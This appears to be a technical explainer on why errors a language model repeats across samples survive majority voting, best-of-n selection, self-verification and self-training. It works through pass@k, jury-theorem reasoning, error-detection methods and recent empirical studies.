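# Systematic errors that survive best-of-n selection and self-improvement loops

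## How sampling, selection and self-training work

A large language model continues a text by estimating which words are likely to come next and picking one partly at random, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. Developers use this variation by collecting many answers to a question and selecting one, which often beats a single attempt. They also use it to train the model further on its own better answers, which is called self-training or self-improvement.

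Selection and self-training work best when mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, because such mistakes are easy to outvote or discard. But a shared error, which is a wrong answer or other fault that appears in nearly all of a model's samples for a question, can win a vote, get past a selector that has the same weakness, and enter the training data as if it were correct. How often this happens depends on the details of each procedure and on how the model's probability is divided between right and wrong answers.

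### Drawing an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values make improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. Models usually write out their reasoning before a final answer, so many different texts can lead to the same answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it.

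Three invented questions show how much the shape of this distribution matters. In each case, samples are drawn independently. On Question A, a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. On Question B, it gives the right answer 10% of the time, one particular wrong answer 85% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 5%. On Question C, it gives the right answer one time in a million.

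### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the probability that a model gives to correct answers: 0.4 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.000001 on C. It decides how many samples it takes to see a correct one. The related measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a sample is right with probability p, then k independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

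With 16 samples on B, the chance of at least one right answer is about 81%, since each sample has a 0.9 chance of being wrong and 0.9^16 is roughly 0.185. On C, where each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, 16 samples have almost no chance of including a right answer. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 693,000 samples (ln 2 divided by one millionth).

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
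|---|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 40% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Most frequent of 16 answers is right | over 90% | under 0.1% | practically never |
| At least one of 16 is right (pass@16) | 99.97% | 81% | 0.0016% |
| Samples for an even chance of one right answer | 2 | 7 | about 693,000 |

In practice, the probability p that a single sample is correct is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k by drawing n ≥ k samples, counting the number c that are correct, and computing 1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k). The fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives an estimate that is biased low.

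Averages over a benchmark can mislead as well. A single sample is right one time in six on average across A, B and C, and putting 1/6 into the formula gives a pass@16 of 95%. The true average is 60%, because most of the extra samples on A are redundant and those on C add almost nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this shortfall appears whenever questions differ in difficulty. They call the average pass@k over a benchmark "coverage", as do Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Monkeys*, which made repeated sampling a research topic of its own.

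### Choosing one answer

Having a right answer among sixteen is of little use to someone who cannot tell which it is. A selector picks the answer, and it can be a vote, the model itself, a reward model (a network trained to score answers), a program or a person. The general method, best-of-n, is to draw n answers, score each with the selector, and return the one with the highest score. If the selector is a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the success rate of best-of-n is exactly pass@n.

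Chen and colleagues measured how much a weaker selector lowers the share of problems solved. Codex-S, a version of OpenAI's early programming model Codex, solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each. The researchers then drew 100 samples per problem and applied two selectors to the same samples. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability under the model raised the figure to 44.5%, while picking one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%.

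Majority vote, also called self-consistency, needs no separate scorer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompt a model to reason step by step, sample several reasoning paths, and return the most common final answer. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on the paper's hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do.

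In majority voting, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other single answer, not more than half, so voting usually succeeds on Question A even though most samples are wrong. Sixteen samples contain on average 6.4 right answers and 0.8 of each wrong one, and the right answer wins more than nine times in ten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time.

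The textbook also says that the method improves steadily with more samples, but Question B is a counterexample. One sample is right 10% of the time. With three samples, the right answer gets at least two votes only 2.8% of the time, and with sixteen it practically never wins. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that the vote converges to the model's most common answer as samples accumulate, so accuracy on a question tends to one if that answer is right and to zero if it is wrong. Over a benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Best-of-n with a reward model has no such fixed limit. A perfect scorer would reach pass@n, a scorer that only tracks frequency would do no better than the vote, and real reward models fall in between.

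### Training on selected samples

Selection improves one reply without changing the model, while self-training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The base model is the model before self-training.

The simpler procedure is fine-tuning on selected samples, or rejection sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the usual form, which is to sample several solutions to each training problem, keep those whose final answer is correct, and train on them as if they were human-written examples. Training raises the probability of the kept text. With 16 samples per question and a reference answer to check against, A contributes 6.4 solutions on average, B contributes 1.6, and C contributes none. The training data therefore contain more solutions to questions the model already handles well, a bias that *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026)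 tries to correct by directing more sampling effort at hard problems. If a majority vote replaces the reference answer, B contributes on average between 13 and 14 copies of its wrong answer. Each copy is a pseudo-label, which is an answer from the model that training treats as correct.

Group-based reinforcement learning also makes use of the rejected samples. Its best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced while building a mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the steps:

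1. Sample a group of answers to one question.
2. Give each answer a reward, for instance 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

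In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with related methods.

Suppose a group of 16 samples on Question B contains two right answers and fourteen copies of the common wrong one. With a checker, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The update makes the rare right answers much more likely. If the reward instead goes to samples that agree with the group's most frequent answer, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.38 and each right one −2.65, so the update makes the only correct answers less likely. Majority-vote training repeats this kind of update many times. On Question C, both schemes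 fail. With a checker, all sixteen rewards are zero, so no sample has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. With a vote, any reward goes to a wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning that uses a reference answer, a test or a proof checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or, more plainly, "RL with a checker". Developers often combine the procedures. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts with thousands of collected examples of conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then a second stage of reinforcement learning.

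### The jury theorem and the worth of a vote

The argument for voting dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group deciding between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states the result in modern form. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches one. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of eleven and about 98% in a group of 101.

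The theorem's independence assumption is hard to satisfy. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, so a misleading witness misleads them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that also applies to sampling. Votes become independent if all the common influences are held fixed, but then voters must be right more often than wrong under every set of influences, and under misleading ones they are not. For a language model, the main common influence is the question itself. Sampled answers to Question B are independent draws, but each is right only 10% of the time, so they fail the theorem's other assumption, that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

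A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the cost of dependence. Score each of N votes 1 if right and 0 if wrong. When the votes are independent, the variance of their average is p(1 − p)/N. When every pair has correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

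*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of r = 0.3. Their effective number, N_eff, is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8/3.1, or about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more votes hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

The formula gives the variance of an average, which doesn't by itself determine how accurate the majority is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a group whose members, with probability r, all copy one common vote and otherwise vote independently. If r is 0.3 and each member is 60% accurate, the cap is still 3.3 votes, but as the group grows its majority approaches an accuracy of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 100%, or 88%. Three independent voters would reach 65%. The formula also distinguishes only right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't account for the scattering of errors that lets the vote succeed on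 Question A. For that reason, *Cognitive Cells* (2026) treats the formula's predicted accuracy as a conservative lower bound on open-ended tasks.

### Sharing across samples, questions and models

Error correlation can mean several things, depending on what shares the error.

Samples of one question can share an error, as in Question B, where the same wrong answer keeps coming back. The correlation r does not detect this. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of 256 samples per problem from one small model and found that a problem's success rate barely changed between runs, with a correlation of about 0.0007. The draws were effectively independent, but the vote still failed on more than half of the problems because the answers were concentrated on a few values. The negative correlations that Nitarach reports for single questions are an artefact of the estimator, which compares the votes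 on one question with their own average and so returns −1/(N − 1) for any mixture of right and wrong votes.

When many questions are pooled, there is a large correlation between whether one sample is right and whether another sample for the same question is right. Bay and Yearick found values between 0.4 and 0.6 on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The correlation arises because questions differ in difficulty. If one sample is right, the question is probably easy, so the next sample is probably right too. Even the three invented questions have a pooled correlation of 0.21. Because of this correlation, ten thousand samples per problem estimate a model's benchmark accuracy about as precisely as two independent samples per problem would. The correlation does not show that wrong answers to different questions have a common cause.

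For training, errors are shared across questions when they have a common cause. For example, a model that misremembers a formula will fail on every problem that needs it, perhaps with a different wrong number each time. Because all questions train the same parameters, errors from many questions can together push those parameters in a consistent direction.

Different models can share errors as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 human annotators had labelled. The mean correlation between two models' errors was about 0.39, which by the formula makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

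### Two ways to fail

When a system returns a wrong answer after many samples, either no sample was right or the selector did not choose a right one. Bay and Yearick's data give a rough breakdown for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 500 MATH problems with 256 samples each. The vote was right on 45% of the problems. On another 43%, a right answer was among the samples but lost the vote, as on Question B. On the remaining 12%, no sample was right. The model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of all problems, so in more than half of the vote's successes the right answer won without a majority, as on Question A.

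When a right answer loses the vote, drawing more samples does little to help. Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000 for a larger Llama model, and the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. With the same increase, the largest gain in accuracy from voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Extra samples helped when tests could be used to select among them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with test suites, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250.

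The two failures are easy to confuse when comparing results from different numbers of samples. Nitarach entered an olympiad-level competition with a system that voted over eight samples and solved 39.3 of 50 problems on average. In the organisers' analysis, the same model's pass@20 was about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote, but part of it may come from the twelve additional samples.

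If none of the samples is right, a better selector cannot help, and drawing more samples helps only when coverage is not too small. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of eight Pythia models on a set of competitive programming tasks, and none of the models solved any task. This result puts an upper bound on coverage but does not show that it is zero. On Question C, 10,000 samples would contain no right answer 99 times in 100, and would then look the same as samples on a question the model could never solve.

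## Questions a model gets wrong the same way every time

On Question B, one sample in ten was right. In a more extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer, so the vote is unanimous and best-of-n has no correct answer to choose. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these cases self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. To identify them, they take a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it is wrong, draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. Two answers match if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers match, and inconsistent otherwise.

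An error can pass this test even when the right answer has some probability. A model that gives some other answer 5% of the time will still produce 15 identical samples in a row 46% of the time. The low temperature also makes alternatives appear less often. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the token probabilities before rescaling them, so an 80 to 20 split between two tokens becomes 94 to 6. For some self-consistent errors, coverage may therefore be a few percent, and a perfect checker could find a right answer among enough samples.

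Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but resampling exposes a smaller share of them.

### Why the model's own uncertainty misses them

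Many methods for detecting errors assume that a model's answers vary when it is likely to be wrong. One of the best known is semantic entropy. It groups several sampled answers by meaning and computes

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. The method treats a high value as a sign of error.

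Tan and colleagues tested this and other detectors on each kind of error separately. They scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
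|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on the trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on the science questions | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors across four models and two sets of questions. It fails largely by definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy. Right answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more suspect than the errors and pushes the score below 0.5.

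The other rows are more informative because their detectors do not compare samples. A probe is a small network trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations. Its scores show that the activations contain some information about correctness that the samples do not reveal. But a probe needs labelled examples, and it works less well on subjects it was not trained on. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a second model.

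### High agreement on difficult questions

Samples can also mostly agree on a wrong answer without being unanimous. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Fifty-three members of a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using prompts they wrote themselves. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the results for gpt-4.1, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 36% of them.

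On 28% of the questions, gpt-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement to everyone who tried the question, usually two or three people with different prompts. Ding cautions that a few questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, so some of these apparent errors may not be the model's.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes, but most of the mistakes they still make are consistent too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions in several versions, such as reworded, translated or with the options reordered. The models answered about 91% correctly. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across versions, and in 77.7% of those the wrong answer was identical every time.

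That 60% should be compared with the 90% of all answers that were this consistent. Consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time and inconsistent ones about 34% of the time, so consistency was still useful evidence of correctness. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third. Ding also found that agreement and correctness were positively but weakly correlated in every comparison.

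Getting the same right answer in every sample is also a poor guide to whether a model will keep giving that answer when the prompt changes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context to the prompt reduced its accuracy to 33.8%.

### What this does to a vote

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how consistent errors affect voting by drawing 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

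Both results are possible because voting lowers accuracy slightly on many questions and raises it a lot on a few. With 64 samples, for instance, voting would lower accuracy by ten percentage points on Question B and raise it by nearly sixty on Question A. The share of questions harmed therefore makes voting look worse than it is. That share will be high on any test where the most common answer is usually wrong.

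Bahuguna tried relying on a small vote only when agreement was high, accepting the leading answer among eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed and otherwise voting over 64. This used fewer samples than always voting over 64 but was no more accurate. When at least 75% of all Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

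Individual samples gave no better warning. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter that Qwen chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the leading answer, the odds in favour of the chosen letter were typically at least 780 million to one. Among samples for the same question, the margin was not detectably larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Bahuguna infers that the written reasoning settles the answer before the model produces the letter, so the letter's probability reflects the reasoning's conclusion and not its quality.

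Bahuguna could not explain why agreement itself fails. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) narrowed the possibilities by testing whether samples behave like independent draws. For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate how often a model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and compared the result with a batch they had set aside.

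In five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement when the vote was wrong, both on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences between participants' prompts may explain the rest on AIME. Wrong majorities thus look much like Question B, though the analysis does not show why a model favours one wrong answer over others.

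### Turning reasoning on and off

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Comparing one with an ordinary model does not isolate the effect of those steps, because the two also differ in training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing those parameters. The models answered each question in five benchmarks eight times.

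The main measure is how often wrong answers coincide. If n samples for a question are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

This is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, have the same answer. Suppose six samples are wrong, four of them give the same answer, and the other two each give a different one. Then C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples:

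| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. They are not fully independent, since they involve only two models and the same questions, and four of the ten differences are too uncertain to be evidence on their own. Reasoning also leaves fewer and harder questions unsolved, and errors on those might coincide more anyway. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in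 all nine comparisons that still had enough questions.

Reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which the spread of errors matters. If most samples are right, the vote succeeds no matter how the wrong ones are distributed, so Althoubi counted the questions with at most three right samples out of eight. Turning reasoning on lowered their share in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, a 2.7-fold reduction. On GPQA Diamond, the reduction was only about 1.4-fold.

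With reasoning on, a vote is less likely to produce the right answer to a question that most samples get wrong, but there are fewer such questions. Althoubi compared four reasoning and four non-reasoning models on MATH-500, counting each Qwen3 mode as a model. Voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models made far fewer errors with a single sample, so voting cut errors by about a quarter in both groups.

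The balance is only rough, since on the other four benchmarks voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models'. The evidence that concentration itself harms voting is also weak. When only a minority of samples were right, voting still produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were so few such questions that the difference could be due to chance.

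Althoubi finds that reasoning concentrates errors and presents this as the explanation that Bahuguna lacked. It can be only part of the explanation, since Bahuguna's models had no separate reasoning mode. Reasoning also strengthened a concentration that Qwen3 already showed on GPQA Diamond. With reasoning off, its wrong answers matched more than 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

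### Why weighting votes by confidence does not help

Althoubi tested whether giving more weight to samples that seem more trustworthy improves on plain majority voting. Six weighting schemes each used one signal, such as token probabilities, answer length or the number of hedging words, and a seventh combined all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, five appeared to differ from it, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

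The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. When all eight samples share an error, no positive weights can change the outcome. If only a few samples are right, they need much higher weights than the rest to win, but Bahuguna's measurements suggest that their token probabilities do not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

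A signal can also change direction, as in the combined scheme for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where a high probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples, or votes over more than eight samples.

### Trying different prompts

Changing the instructions might lead a model away from a repeated mistake. Nitarach tested this in the olympiad-level competition mentioned earlier, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3). The system normally used the same prompt for all eight samples from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For the experiment, Nitarach changed the prompt for some samples, instructing the model to try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

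| Prompts used for the eight samples | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight original | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Eight small cases | 37 |
| Eight backwards | 39 |
| Eight classify | 36 |

Nitarach's conclusion that more variety steadily lowers the score is more precise than the data support. Two of the three mixtures scored slightly above the average, and repeated runs of the unchanged system varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. Scores with a fifth prompt, which told the model to write code first, also varied, from 41 problems in the first run to 38 and 34 in the next two. Still, none of the mixtures brought a large improvement, whereas switching to a smaller model lowered the score by about eight problems.

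One explanation is that the alternative prompts were weaker. Used alone, each solved fewer problems than the original prompt did on average, so any benefit from variety had to make up for less accurate samples. Nitarach also argues that random sampling at temperature 1 already provides enough variety, but the negative correlations offered as evidence are the artefact described in the previous section. If the argument is right, different prompts should help more at temperature 0.5, but in one run each, the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original prompt 38.

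Different instructions may also have led to the same wrong answers. This is plausible because many errors in Ding's results recurred under prompts written by different people. Nitarach's scores do not show whether the wrong answers changed, so they cannot confirm this or rule it out.

### Where repeated errors come from

Answer position is one cause with experimental support. Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 GPQA Diamond questions. Majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. The majority chose the same option text across the different orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there. The sample is small, and the uncertainty ranges for the drop in accuracy overlap.

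The position of the answer options cannot fully explain these errors. When Zhang, Gondara and Novikova reordered or relabelled the options, the model chose the same wrong answer in all versions for every error they classed as consistent. Wrong answers also coincide on open-ended mathematics problems, which have no options to reorder.

The clearest evidence about training data comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with facts such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on texts describing half of them. A person's surname determined a given fact with a probability the researchers chose, and otherwise the fact was random. They then asked the models about people not in the training data.

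Some detectors could identify the models' false answers when surnames carried no information, but most failed when surnames determined the facts 90% of the time and the models gave confident answers that fitted the surname. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the link between surnames and facts grew stronger. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better. The experiment changed only the strength of this link, so it shows that a pattern in the training data can cause confident errors even when every statement in the data is true. The detectors measured confidence and internal activations, and did not compare repeated samples.

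Wang, Dong and colleagues found a matching pattern in GPT-5 and three other large models. The more often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles, the more often ten samples agreed. This is only a correlation, and pairs of names that often appear together may differ from other pairs in many other ways.

In the surname experiment, a missing fact made errors hard to detect only when combined with a strong association. All the people in the training data appeared equally often, so the experiment does not show what happens to a fact seen once or twice, and any separate effect of rarity is still conjecture.

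The evidence that common misconceptions cause these errors is indirect. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly, such as those about popular myths. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of internal activations. This would be expected if models confidently repeat false beliefs from their training text, but it does not show that any error came from that text. Tan and colleagues also suggest misconceptions in training data as a cause, but leave the controlled experiments to others.

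Fine-tuning may also contribute. Ding notes that training on human preferences can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right, which would fit the high agreement of gpt-4.1. Tan and colleagues mention biases from supervised training as another possibility. Neither study compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, so this too is conjecture. Althoubi's experiment does not test the effect of fine-tuning, because the parameters were the same in both modes.

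## When the grader shares the error

A vote selects an answer only by how often it appears. The model that produced the answers could be a better selector because it can check each one for mistakes. This works if the model can recognise the mistakes it makes when answering. But whatever makes the model likely to give a wrong answer may also make it judge that answer correct. A reward model can have the same weakness if it was trained on the judgments of people who found the wrong answer convincing.

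### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a model's judgement adds. Let J(f) be the average score of answers from a model f, which is its accuracy when each answer is simply right or wrong. A model g rates each answer, and a function w turns the rating û_g into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling gives a new distribution, f[w(û_g)]. The generation-verification gap is

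gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If each weight is 0 or 1, the gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers.

On Question B, 10% of the answers are right. Suppose the model accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 9 right and 27 wrong ones pass, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 25% and the gap is 15 percentage points. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however strict the check. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, the gap is negative and filtering makes the training data worse. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score, here 15/90, or 17%.

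The tests used Qwen, Llama and Yi models without instruction training, with 128 answers per question and one judgement per answer. On GSM8K and MATH, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before rating an answer. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap. The relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least for some methods.

On other tasks, the gap did not follow the apparent difficulty of checking. These are results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on small four-by-four Sudoku puzzles:

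| Model size | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that lacks a fact has little to check an answer against, which would explain the near-zero gaps on factual questions. Checking a Sudoku grid takes no outside knowledge and is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models benefited, presumably because the smaller ones could not carry out the check.

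When Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained four Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered GSM8K answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models had become less likely to find some right answers that they used to produce occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on wrong ones. On Question B, this would mean losing the 10% of answers that were right.

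### Recognising facts without recalling them

More recent work finds a large gap between recognising facts and producing them, although it measures the gap differently from earlier work. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers before they lost the ability to recognise them.

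After training on an updated fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A model in this state cannot use its own judgement to remove outdated answers from a set of samples.

OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was also better at recognising correct answers than recalling them. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right final score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If it judges one right score and one wrong score independently, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

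These figures do not contradict the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues altered the scores, whereas Song and colleagues had models check their own wrong answers. A model already assigns high probability to its own wrong answers, so it is probably worse at rejecting them than at rejecting an altered score. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n, and their results do not show that a model can detect its own factual mistakes.

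### Repeating the check

If one judgement is unreliable, taking a majority vote over several might seem to help. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this on worked solutions to linear equations. The models judged whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid. Some solutions took the usual route, while others included valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides. On the unusual solutions, the models' judgements were correct this often:

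| Model | Final answer, one judgement | Final answer, vote of seven | Steps, one judgement | Steps, vote of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.3% | 32.0% | 54.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 67.9% | 25.0% | 63.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned for this task | 76.5% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 84.5% |

The models often marked valid steps as wrong because they were unfamiliar. GPT-OSS rejected 76% of the valid but unusual solutions when it judged each one once. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a mistaken rule when a model applies it consistently, but helps once training has corrected the rule.

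This explanation is plausible, but it cannot account for the size of the drop. If single samples were right 76% of the time, a vote of seven would be right at least 70% of the time. The vote would do worst if the model were always right about two-thirds of the solutions and right 29% of the time about the rest. Something besides voting must have changed. The single judgements used deterministic decoding, while the votes used random samples, which may have been less accurate. The voted results also contradict one another. On valid unusual solutions, GPT-OSS reported no faulty step 96% of the time but called the steps valid only 19% of the time. A fault in how the replies were produced or combined may explain this, so the experiment is weak evidence about voting.

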